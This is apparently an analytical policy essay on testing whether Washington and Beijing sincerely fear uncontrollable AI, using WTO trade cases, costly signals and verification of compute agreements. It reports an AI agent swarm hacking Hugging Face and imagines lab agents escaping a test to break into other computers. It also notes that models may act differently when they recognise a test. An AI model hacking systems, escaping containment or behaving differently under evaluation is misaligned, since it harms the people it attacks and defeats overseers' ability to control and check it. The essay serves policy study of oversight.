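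In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body reviewed Europe's explanations for the difference and agreed with the panel that it was unjustifiable, but declined to find a disguised restriction on trade. As evidence of such a restriction, the panel had cited the size of the difference and signs that Europe wanted to reduce its beef surplus. It had also noted that European farmers had used the hormones less than North American farmers before the ban, so they had less to lose.

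The Appellate Body gave more weight to the history of the ban. Documents from the time showed deep public anxiety about studies linking the hormones to cancer and about black-market veterinary drugs. Some member states had allowed the hormones and others had banned them, so Europe needed a common rule for its internal market. The ban also applied to Europe's own farmers, who couldn't use the hormones even for meat they wanted to export.

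The panel had compared the added hormones that Europe restricted with the unrestricted hormones that occur naturally in foods such as eggs and broccoli. The Appellate Body also rejected this comparison as absurd, because restricting the natural hormones would have required a huge intrusion into ordinary life. Similarly, an analyst shouldn't accuse a government of bad faith just because it regulates the most powerful AI models but not spreadsheets.

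Europe lost the case anyway, because it had no risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban. A measure can therefore rest on poor evidence without being a pretext. This matters for AI because a frightened government may act before anyone can say how likely a loss of control is. In the salmon ruling, the Appellate Body called the lack of a proper assessment a "strong indication" that a measure is really about trade, but the hormone case shows that other evidence can outweigh it.

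An American ban on Chinese open models would resemble the salmon ban if Washington let American companies publish equally capable ones. A ban that covered both countries' models would be closer to the hormone ban. Even that might be a pretext, because a rule that applies to everyone can still mostly affect foreigners. For example, a ban on open weights would have little effect on American companies that already keep theirs closed.

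A frightened government can fail this test because different ministries write its rules, a company lobbies for an exemption, or it is afraid to restrict its own army. An analyst who looks hard enough will also find some inconsistency in any large body of rules. Europe complained that its opponents had picked one or two substances out of the 10,000 to 15,000 veterinary medicines it allowed. If an honest government treated 1 per cent of comparable pairs differently by accident, someone who checked 100 unrelated pairs would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. Analysts should choose their comparisons before they look at the results.

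### What courts can demand

A trade panel can press a government to explain itself, because once the complaining country has made an initial case, the government has to answer it or risk losing. The panels in these two cases had risk assessments, drafts and legislative records, and independent scientists answered their questions. Both governments could challenge the evidence and appeal.

The Chinese and American governments have no duty to explain themselves to each other's intelligence agencies. If analysts find no risk assessment behind a Chinese warning, they can't tell whether officials never made one or kept it secret. They rarely see drafts that would reveal a sudden change of mind. They also can't call a minister as a witness or treat a refusal to answer as an admission.

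Analysts can use informants and intercepted messages, and they can report that they are 60 per cent sure, whereas a panel has to reach a ruling. But the panel's question is easier, because it judges a particular measure and can infer a lot from how the measure works, while an analyst may have to interpret a speech that no measure follows.

Even courts depend on governments' cooperation. In June 2020 the WTO's Appellate Body issued what Third World Network described as its last report for the time being, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

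If a government wanted its rival to believe its fear was real, it could volunteer the information a panel would demand. It could publish the assessment behind its AI restrictions, including an estimate of how likely the danger is, and explain why it did not restrict similar systems. Its rival could easily ask for this in talks.

### Do officials say the same thing in private?

A government that is really afraid should express that fear in communications it expects to stay private, such as orders to its ministries or talks with close allies. If it is pretending, those communications should be calmer or discuss how well its public warnings are working. Alarm expressed in private was among the best evidence that Soviet leaders were worried about American power in 1983.

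Officials can lie to a rival government as easily in private as in public. But Patell and Guest think regular meetings help, because a government can keep renewing its assurances and its rival can watch for a change in its aims.

Orders with practical consequences are the most informative private evidence. Ordering a laboratory to disconnect a model from the internet is stronger evidence of real fear than a secret speech about the dangers of AI, because the laboratory loses time by obeying the order.

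A government that is feigning concern can avoid detection by sharing its real view with only a few people. Everyone else in the government would then believe the alarm and repeat it sincerely, and a rival's spies would report that it was genuine. The government could also plant documents for its rival to find. Officials who repeat their leader's opinion only to protect their careers may also sound as if they share it.

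A government that really is afraid can fail the test if its officials play down the danger to calm an ally or an investor. A spy might also have access only to a ministry that disagrees with the leadership. In a government of thousands, one relaxed official is weak evidence that the fear is a pretext.

### Did the alarm come before the interest?

Real fear of AI should follow the evidence about AI. Feigned alarm should rise and fall with the government's interests, so a pretext is a poor explanation if the government was worried before it could gain anything by saying so and stays worried after the gain has disappeared. Timing has mattered in a similar way in trade law. The unexplained change between the draft and the final report counted against Australia, while Europe defended its rules on hormones partly by pointing to their long history, which went back to 1981.

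This test works best when a government's interests change but the danger doesn't. For example, a state that is behind in AI might call for a limit on AI development and then catch up. If it dropped the proposal as soon as the limit would have restricted it too, its earlier alarm would look like a tactic.

Such changes are rare and hard to interpret. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Communist Party reasserted control over technology companies between 2020 and late 2022, then loosened restrictions to help the economy. The crackdown seems to have been about the Party's control over companies, so the later loosening is weak evidence about any fear of losing control of AI, though a cynic could say that Beijing stopped caring about safety once it became expensive.

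The history also finds that China's technological confidence and economic growth, the two main influences on its AI policy, have recently moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. That makes Beijing harder to predict, but its choices may also reveal more about its priorities, because policies that once served both interests may now serve only one.

A government that foresaw how useful alarm would be could pass a test of timing by professing alarm for years before using it, and by repeating it afterwards to avoid embarrassment. A government that is really afraid can fail the test because the same advance in AI often creates both the danger and the ulterior motive. If a rival releases a much stronger model, a frightened government and a jealous one may both raise the alarm the next day. Sincere alarm can also end when new leaders take over who don't share it.

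### Does the government accept losses at home?

A government that fears uncontrollable AI should be willing to delay a profitable model, restrict a favoured company or slow a military project that it thinks might end in disaster, while one that is feigning fear will prefer measures that burden foreigners instead.

A loss should count as evidence of real fear only if the government wouldn't have accepted it for other reasons. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting AI models to follow their developers' rules. Companies and governments already want models that follow instructions, so paying for this research is weak evidence of any further motive.

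Founding a safety body also takes little effort. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside an AI summit in Paris. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether the association was a serious commitment or "mostly talk", and looked first at safety work inside China. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper judged that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and suggested watching for concrete commitments. The China Media Project goes further and wants to measure Beijing's promises against the safety failures it has left unresolved at home.

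A government that is feigning fear can appear sincere by accepting losses that serve another purpose. It could restrict companies it already wanted to control, or cancel a failing project and give safety as the reason. An analyst should check whether the government had already been trying to do either.

A government that really fears uncontrollable AI may still make no visible sacrifice. It may fear losing the race even more than losing control, be too weak to stand up to its companies, or stop a project in secret. A lack of visible sacrifice is therefore much weaker evidence of a pretext than a real sacrifice is of fear.

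### Will it open its own laboratories?

A government that wants a slowdown agreement because it is frightened needs to check on its rival, so it should be willing to let the rival check on it in return. A government that is feigning fear and plans to cheat should resist inspection. Dong, who wants independent tests of AI models, concedes that from Washington's perspective a pledge without outside checks offers little reassurance, "however sincere it may be".

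A government can offer to let rivals verify its compliance with an AI agreement and still cheat. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about can't do what the agreement forbids and that no other powerful systems are hidden. The second is harder, and might require the rival to track large amounts of computing power across the country. A government feigning concern could welcome inspectors to one laboratory and train its best model in another. An offer is therefore more convincing if the inspectors can choose where to go.

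Refusing inspection is weak evidence of pretence, because governments that really fear AI also have secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and are spread throughout the economy and the army.

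States could accept nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station revealed little about their tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors of advanced AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They suggest the leading states and companies make military AI easy to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware. Inspectors could then visit a civilian laboratory without learning about weapons, so a refusal to admit them would look more suspicious.

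Dong is more optimistic that inspections could reveal less about a model. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of what the model did and use cryptography to prove to outsiders that an event took place, without revealing the model's weights or data. These methods are still at an early stage, and Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The details of a government's offer can help show whether its fear is real. An essay in War on the Rocks lists four questions about inspection: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a breach soon enough. A sincere government that had to refuse full inspection should still be able to answer these questions and propose something smaller. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests, for example, that the United States and China tell each other where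 their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. A government feigning concern could lie about its systems, but satellites might expose a false list of large data centres.

### Proposals for costly signals in AI

In October 2023, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made an early attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI. It looked for examples of each of the four mechanisms that Quek describes. It examined how governments and companies can reveal their intentions in AI generally, and many of its examples are steps that a government with no fear of losing control might also take.

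| Mechanism | CSET's examples | Why a government might do it without fear |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public promises to test models, votes in international bodies | Breaking the promise may cost little |
| Sunk costs | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities | Testing helps companies improve their products |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | The state can keep a closer watch on its companies |
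| Reducible costs | Research on models whose workings people can interpret | Models that people understand are more useful |

CSET also warns that signals can misfire. When Washington promotes "democratic AI", it may alienate partners who don't share democratic values and invite accusations of hypocrisy. Private companies have their own interests, and foreign officials may misread their actions. CSET recommends that governments practise using costly signals in exercises and discuss them with competitors, so that each side learns how the other would interpret them.

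Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure could convince a rival of American restraint, and suggest combining several. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before the United States launched a first strike.

A government could adapt these ideas to show that it really fears losing control of AI. It could put in charge people who had worried about the problem long before doing so was useful. It could pass a law on when developers must shut a model down, and make the law hard to relax. It could also adapt Patell and Guest's idea of keeping AI chips abroad, so that it would lose the chips if it broke a limit on training.

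Chips that seem valuable today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest also worry that new rules on AI weapons could convince a rival that the United States had discovered something. Likewise, a government that suddenly stopped a project out of fear might persuade its rival that the project was close to success and worth copying.

More ambitiously, Patell and Guest consider making the feared action impossible, for instance with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A comparable measure for loss of control would be hardware that physically couldn't train a model above an agreed size. The owner's sincerity would matter less, but the rival would still have to check that the owner had no other hardware.

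In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. But assurances may take a long time to work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that reputations change slowly and that people pay most attention to what fits their existing suspicions. He expects a government's actions to count for more than its words when the two conflict. If a state has raced for years, one concession probably won't change its rival's mind.

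### How the tests compare

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how difficult it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. It also notes that a signal's meaning can change as people respond to perverse incentives. For example, governments that know their rivals look for delayed models may start announcing delays they had already planned. The tests will therefore work better on what governments did before anyone was watching for it.

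The ranking below is a judgement based on how hard each test is to fake and how easily outsiders can observe the result. Accepting losses at home comes first because the losses hurt a government that is pretending more than one that is afraid, and they are often public. Private statements come last only because outsiders rarely hear them, and an agency with a well-placed source could reasonably move them near the top.

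| Rank | Test | How hard to fake | How observable | Why a frightened government might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It accepts losses at home | Hard, unless the loss serves another aim | Often public, but it may stop some projects in secret | It fears losing the race more |
| 2 | It offers verification of itself | Hard if inspectors choose the sites, easier if the host does | The offer is visible, but hidden sites are not | Inspectors could learn other secrets |
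| 3 | It treats similar risks alike | Fairly hard across many rules | Most civilian rules are public, but military ones may not be | Ministries disagree or companies win exemptions |
| 4 | Its proposals limit its own strengths | Easy if the rival is sure to refuse, harder if it might accept | Usually visible once talks begin | It distrusts the rival's laboratories |
| 5 | Its alarm came before the interest and outlasts it | Fairly hard, because it takes years of patience | Statements are public, but interests seldom change clearly | The danger and the interest appeared together |
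| 6 | Its private statements match its public ones | Hard if many officials know the truth, easier if few do | Rarely visible without spies or opened archives | Officials play down the danger to calm allies or investors |

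## Do these motives explain what Washington and Beijing have said and done?

Between May and November 2026, Trump and Xi met three times, and their governments quarrelled over a proposal to slow AI down and made a few small agreements. That record is enough to compare with what either government would probably have done if it had been feigning fear of uncontrollable AI.

### From the Beijing summit to Amodei's essay

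When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but didn't formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Governments and scholars had waited two years for official talks to resume after the meeting in Geneva. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new export controls. An account from Fudan University was more positive, describing the Beijing meeting as a step towards a more pragmatic dialogue on AI.

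On September 8th, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies thought the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which went further than the White House's April memo. China called the accusation groundless.

Four days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

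Amodei combined the slowdown with tighter controls on China. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers, and to crack down on smuggling, the copying of American models and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He thought a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. But he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and he told CBS News that his plan's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

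Amodei speaks for a company that competes with Chinese developers and restricts access to its models in China. Whether or not he is sincere, his warnings are not statements by the American government. The two governments' reactions to them are more useful for judging their motives.

### "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

Beijing's first replies came within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety to hold back China. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

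It isn't clear whether Guo was accusing Amodei of stoking fear of AI or of China, since the essay warned about both. Global Times itself used fear of AI to argue for giving China access to technology. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the same editorial warned that excluding China from global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The argument is convenient for China, but someone who sincerely feared uncontrollable AI could also agree with it, because a shut-out developer might learn about dangerous failures too late.

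### Did Amodei speak for Washington?

The commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as evidence of what the American government wanted, but the government plainly did not want the slowdown. The day after the essay appeared, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI and declared that "whoever wins AI wins".

The ministry had better grounds on export controls. Washington was already restricting chips, and its security agencies had just attacked Chinese developers. On 16 November, Washington also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Amodei had asked for this measure, among others, but that doesn't show he caused it. Officials were under pressure to look firm because a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy had recently led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, and their stated reasons for the rule didn't include AI escaping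 human control. Still, an official in Beijing could observe that Washington had adopted a part of the essay that hurt China and rejected the part that would have slowed American companies.

Chinese officials may also have overestimated how far an American company speaks for its government. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". An official used to giving Chinese companies guidance might naturally assume that Anthropic takes guidance from Washington.

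Trump and Beijing gave opposite reasons for rejecting a slowdown. Trump said that regulating AI would let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News. Beijing said that Amodei's plan, which combined a slowdown with chip controls, would hold China back. Both could be right, since Trump was judging the slowdown alone and Beijing was judging it together with the controls. Amodei presumably added the controls to answer objections like Trump's, but they didn't win Trump over, and they gave Beijing a reason to reject the whole plan.

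### What the two governments agreed in September

The talks continued despite the quarrel. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security.

The commerce ministry later described the AI discussions in that round as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade talks are a strange place to discuss losing control of AI. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke had warned against mixing the subjects, because governments might then trade safety promises for tariff cuts or chips. Washington kept chip controls out of its proposal, but officials who negotiate over tariffs in the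 same round will find it hard to keep the subjects apart. The two governments may also have put AI in the trade talks simply because Bessent and He already had a working relationship.

At the White House on the 24th, Xi called for human control of AI and Trump resisted curbs. According to the Business Times, this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

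The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the name, but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue". Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew how serious an incident would have to be, or what one side would have to tell the other.

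An agreement this vague is weak evidence that either government fears uncontrollable AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks an alert system could be valuable because the two sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities, without first trusting each other. But governments can set up a channel and then not use it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the new system had no role for private companies, which would probably be the first to know about an incident.

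Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, was also quick to write that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A government that wanted to use fear of AI to bring China under strict international limits would hardly have ruled out global governance.

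### What November produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, or the results of any exchange on testing. They may have met quietly, or counted the leaders' meeting as the promised round.

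That meeting took place on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Three accounts of it differ on what the leaders agreed about AI:

- Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.
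- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's safety risks and AI always under human control. It mentioned neither guardrails nor a military agreement.

The military agreement is the most substantial of these results, if both sides understand it as Bessent does. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and later as covering a "major military operation". Under the broad version, a warship's automatic defences against missiles might break the rule, while the narrow version would leave both armies free to automate a great deal. Both versions would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither would affect a laboratory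 that lost control of a model during training.

Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks. He used a danger to argue for American primacy, but that danger was misuse rather than loss of control, so his argument fits the pattern in the chip rules.

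### What a pretender in Beijing would have done

If China had been feigning alarm to slow the United States, which was ahead, it should have welcomed what happened in September, when the heads of leading American AI companies were calling for a slowdown and American lawmakers were calling for new rules. Beijing could have praised their honesty and urged Washington to listen, but it attacked the essay instead.

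Yet this is weaker evidence against pretence than it seems, because a slowdown combined with tight chip controls would probably have preserved or widened China's lag. A government feigning concern would reject that offer, but so would one that was unconcerned about losing control of AI, or one that was worried but suspected a trap.

Beijing's failure to separate the plan's two halves is more revealing. A government skilfully feigning concern would have rejected the chip controls and welcomed the slowdown, but none of the replies quoted above does this. Guo asked all parties to work together, but he didn't ask American companies to slow down.

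The table shows how an analyst might weigh these responses. The analyst starts by giving equal weight to three explanations of Beijing's conduct. Beijing might be feigning fear to slow the United States. It might have little fear of losing control of AI and mean something else by "human control", such as control by the Party. Or it might be afraid of losing control but distrust Washington. In each cell, the first figure is an invented probability that a government fitting the explanation would have acted as Beijing did, given its earlier actions. The second is the probability of the explanation after accounting for that action.

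| What Beijing did | Feigning fear to slow the United States | Little fear of losing control | Afraid but distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked Amodei's essay | 80%, giving 32% | 90%, giving 36% | 80%, giving 32% |
| Didn't welcome the slowdown half | 30%, giving 16% | 90%, giving 53% | 60%, giving 31% |
| Kept calling for human control | 90%, giving 21% | 50%, giving 38% | 90%, giving 41% |

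With these numbers, the attack on the essay barely changes the probabilities, but the failure to welcome a slowdown is strong evidence against pretence. Xi's repeated calls for human control then make fear more likely again, although a government feigning fear might make the same calls. The analyst ends up unable to tell whether the government is afraid but distrustful or has little fear.

The result depends most on the 30 per cent estimate. An especially clever pretender might have kept quiet, because Trump could have cited Beijing's praise for the slowdown as proof that restraint helps China. Raising the estimate to 70 per cent would make pretence the most likely of the three explanations, at 38 per cent. But Global Times didn't behave like a newspaper trying to avoid attention, and analysts should be wary of assuming so much cunning, because almost any behaviour can be explained by supposing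 that a pretender is hiding its enthusiasm for a slowdown.

An even-handed proposal would help distinguish between the explanations. If Washington offered a slowdown that limited both countries and left chip controls as they were, a frightened government might accept it after hard bargaining over inspections, while a government with little fear would have no reason to slow its own companies. Nobody has made Beijing such an offer, and its rejection of Amodei's package can't show how it would respond to one.

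### Reasons for distrust

Distrust is a plausible explanation because Chinese commentators were worried about American safety talks before Amodei wrote anything. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke thinks that officials who have seen Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls now fear that it will use AI safety the same way.

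Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the computing power to build the most advanced models. The question is fair, but the two sides could share information about incidents without sharing chips, and they have already agreed in principle to do so.

But distrust can't be the whole explanation. A distrustful government could still impose strict rules on its own laboratories without asking Washington for anything. Concordia AI, a research group that studies AI safety in China, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any model release in the past year. It also found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI grew by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Researchers are becoming more interested in safety,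 but the government hasn't forced companies to catch up.

Concordia also thinks Chinese concern has shifted from the content AI systems produce towards the actions they take, as companies deploy more agents that can act without constant supervision. If officials share that concern, Xi's phrase may now be more about loss of control than it was a few years ago.

### What a leading state using alarm would have done

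Washington had the chance in September to use fear of uncontrollable AI to justify chip controls. A prominent American executive had linked the two in an essay that other executives had endorsed. If Washington had wanted to use that fear, Trump could have cited their warnings, demanded that allies stop selling China chipmaking machines, and presented the November rule as a way to protect humanity. Instead, he dismissed the warnings, and his officials tightened the controls on other grounds.

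Trump's dismissal of the risk counts strongly against the idea that his administration has been feigning fear of loss of control to win support for its controls. It is weaker evidence that he is really unworried. A leading state that wants to stay ahead can benefit from appearing calm, because this keeps voters and foreign governments from demanding limits on its companies. Trump could therefore have dismissed the risk whether or not he believed it was real, just as a government can profess alarm it doesn't feel.

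Trump's later statements were slightly different. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, but he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may have become more concerned, or he may have found it easier to admit an existing concern once the midterm elections were over. He may also simply have wanted an agreement to announce, and undefined "minimum guardrails" would be enough for that.

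The administration may also not have a single view. Bessent spent part of September and November building a dialogue about shared dangers, while Kratsios was setting limits on it. A rival government may reach different conclusions about what Washington believes depending on whose statements it reads.

### Sceptics on both sides

American sceptics mostly accuse Beijing of wanting time and technology, not of feigning fear, though a government could feign fear to get both. The think-tank account in May described Beijing as stalling, and Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks China uses safety talks to pursue technology. The security agencies' claim about copying adds to the suspicion. If Beijing knew that its companies were extracting abilities from American models while its diplomats proposed cooperation, its talk of mutual safety might be a cover for catching up.

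The sceptics are probably right that Beijing wants to catch up, but it could also be afraid. A frightened government might be keener to build its own advanced models, so that it didn't have to depend on a rival's judgement about what was safe. The think tank was also assessing all of Xi's diplomacy, including Taiwan and tariffs, and the agencies said only that Beijing's awareness was likely.

Chinese sceptics of Washington make an equally direct case. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. George Chen, a partner at an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok more mildly that Beijing sees Washington's wish to widen its lead as the main obstacle to cooperation.

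The three researchers in Global Times are right that Amodei wants to preserve an American lead, which he says openly, and that his company could benefit. But he also asked his own industry to slow down, which could reduce its income. The researchers' evidence shows a conflict of interest at a company, which reveals little about what American officials fear. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose researchers who agreed with its editorial line, so their agreement with one another is less impressive than it looks.

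Both groups have found real motives, but each tends to assume that such a motive fully explains the other side's talk of safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that without more openness, leaders on each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety to win. That belief could lead both countries to develop AI faster even if neither had feigned concern.

### How both governments score on the tests

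The six tests suit Beijing better than Washington, because Beijing says it is alarmed and Trump mostly doesn't. For Washington, they can show whether the government acts more frightened than Trump sounds. The table lists the tests from most to least useful, as ranked earlier.

| Test | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts losses at home | Little public sign. Evidence missing on any models it has stopped in secret | Little sign. Chip controls cost sales, but officials gave other reasons for them |
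| Offers verification of itself | No public offer of inspection. It accepted the incident channel | No public offer of inspection. It proposed the incident channel |
| Treats similar risks alike | Evidence missing on how it would treat a Chinese model that resisted control | Poor. It singles out Chinese models as dangerous |
| Proposes limits on its own strengths | Little sign. It has proposed no limit on its open models | Little sign. Honest alerts would expose American failures, but the duty to send them is undefined |
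| Alarm came before the interest and outlasts it | Mixed. It seemed unworried in 2024 but kept up its calls in 2026 as chip controls tightened | Mixed. Biden's officials named the danger in 2023, Trump dismissed it, then softened after the midterms |
| Private statements match public ones | Evidence missing | Evidence missing |

Neither government has given strong evidence that its concern is sincere. The best evidence for Beijing is timing. Xi repeated his call for human control of AI three days after Washington tightened the chip rules, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy. If the call had been only a way to get American chips, Xi might have dropped it by then. But he had other reasons to keep it, including his ambition to lead on AI governance among developing countries.

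Washington does worst at treating similar risks alike. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A government worried mainly about AI acting against its operators' wishes would have seen American laboratories as at least as pressing a danger as Chinese ones. Bessent's remark about "dangerous" Chinese models makes sense only if he was thinking of people who use AI for attacks, or of China itself. He may have sincerely believed those were dangers.

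The missing evidence on losses at home matters more for Beijing than for Washington. American companies publish a good deal about their failures, and reporters and courts can discover more. Beijing's low score on this measure reflects both its actions and the limits on what it has let others see.

The incident channel could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, and Beijing told Washington before anyone outside had noticed. Beijing would be admitting a failure that its security services would prefer to hide, and giving its critics an argument for tighter controls. A government feigning concern would have little reason to do that. The same would be true if Washington reported the next escape from an American laboratory.

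## Does sincerity matter if an agreement can be verified?

A government can sign an agreement with a rival without being sure that the rival's fear of uncontrollable AI is sincere. It has to decide whether trusting a rival that is pretending would hurt it more than rejecting one that is sincere, and inspections can change that judgment.

### Trusting a pretender or dismissing a sincere rival

Suppose Beijing offers a slowdown agreement and says it fears losing control of AI. If Washington accepts an insincere offer, the United States slows down while China secretly continues. If Washington dismisses a sincere one, both countries keep racing towards a danger that at least one of them fears.

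Let $D$ be the cost of missing an agreement with a sincere rival, $E$ the cost of being deceived by a pretender, and $p$ the probability that the rival is sincere. Refusing the offer has an expected cost of $pD$, and accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$. Accepting is therefore better if

$$p > \frac{E}{D+E}$$

The table applies this rule to invented losses. Its third row adds a loss of 3 from inspections, for example because they reveal secrets. Washington would suffer that loss whether or not Beijing was sincere.

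| Situation | $D$ | $E$ | Probability of sincerity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Verification | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Verification that itself costs 3 | 10 | 5 | 53% |
| No verification, but a missed agreement would be much worse | 40 | 40 | 50% |

In an earlier example, an analyst began 50 per cent confident that the concern was sincere, and a warning that a pretender would probably have given too raised this only to 53 per cent. That is far too low for an unverified agreement but more than enough if verification is easy, in which case the analyst could have recommended signing without hearing the warning.

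But to cut $E$ from 40 to 5, inspectors would need to catch about nine in ten cases of cheating, if cheating causes a loss of 1 when they catch it early and 40 when they miss it.

The last row shows why two American officials could agree about Beijing's sincerity and still disagree about a deal. An official who thinks uncontrollable AI could be catastrophic will see a missed agreement as a serious loss and should accept more risk of being deceived, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary should refuse almost any unverified limit.

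Officials may also refuse agreements more often than the rule recommends. A minister who trusts a cheat will probably be humiliated, but one who rejects a good agreement will be blamed less, because nobody can prove it would have worked.

A sincere government may fail to control its companies, and a pretender may comply because it expects to get caught if it cheats, so the rule's assumption that sincere governments comply and pretenders cheat doesn't always hold. When a pretender complies for this reason, verification replaces trust, since the pretender's insincerity no longer harms its rival.

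### What inspectors could detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses that run thousands of chips for several months.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident that a rival was complying. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work if the staff were loyal to a cheating government. The technical methods need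 much more research before they could withstand a determined state.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

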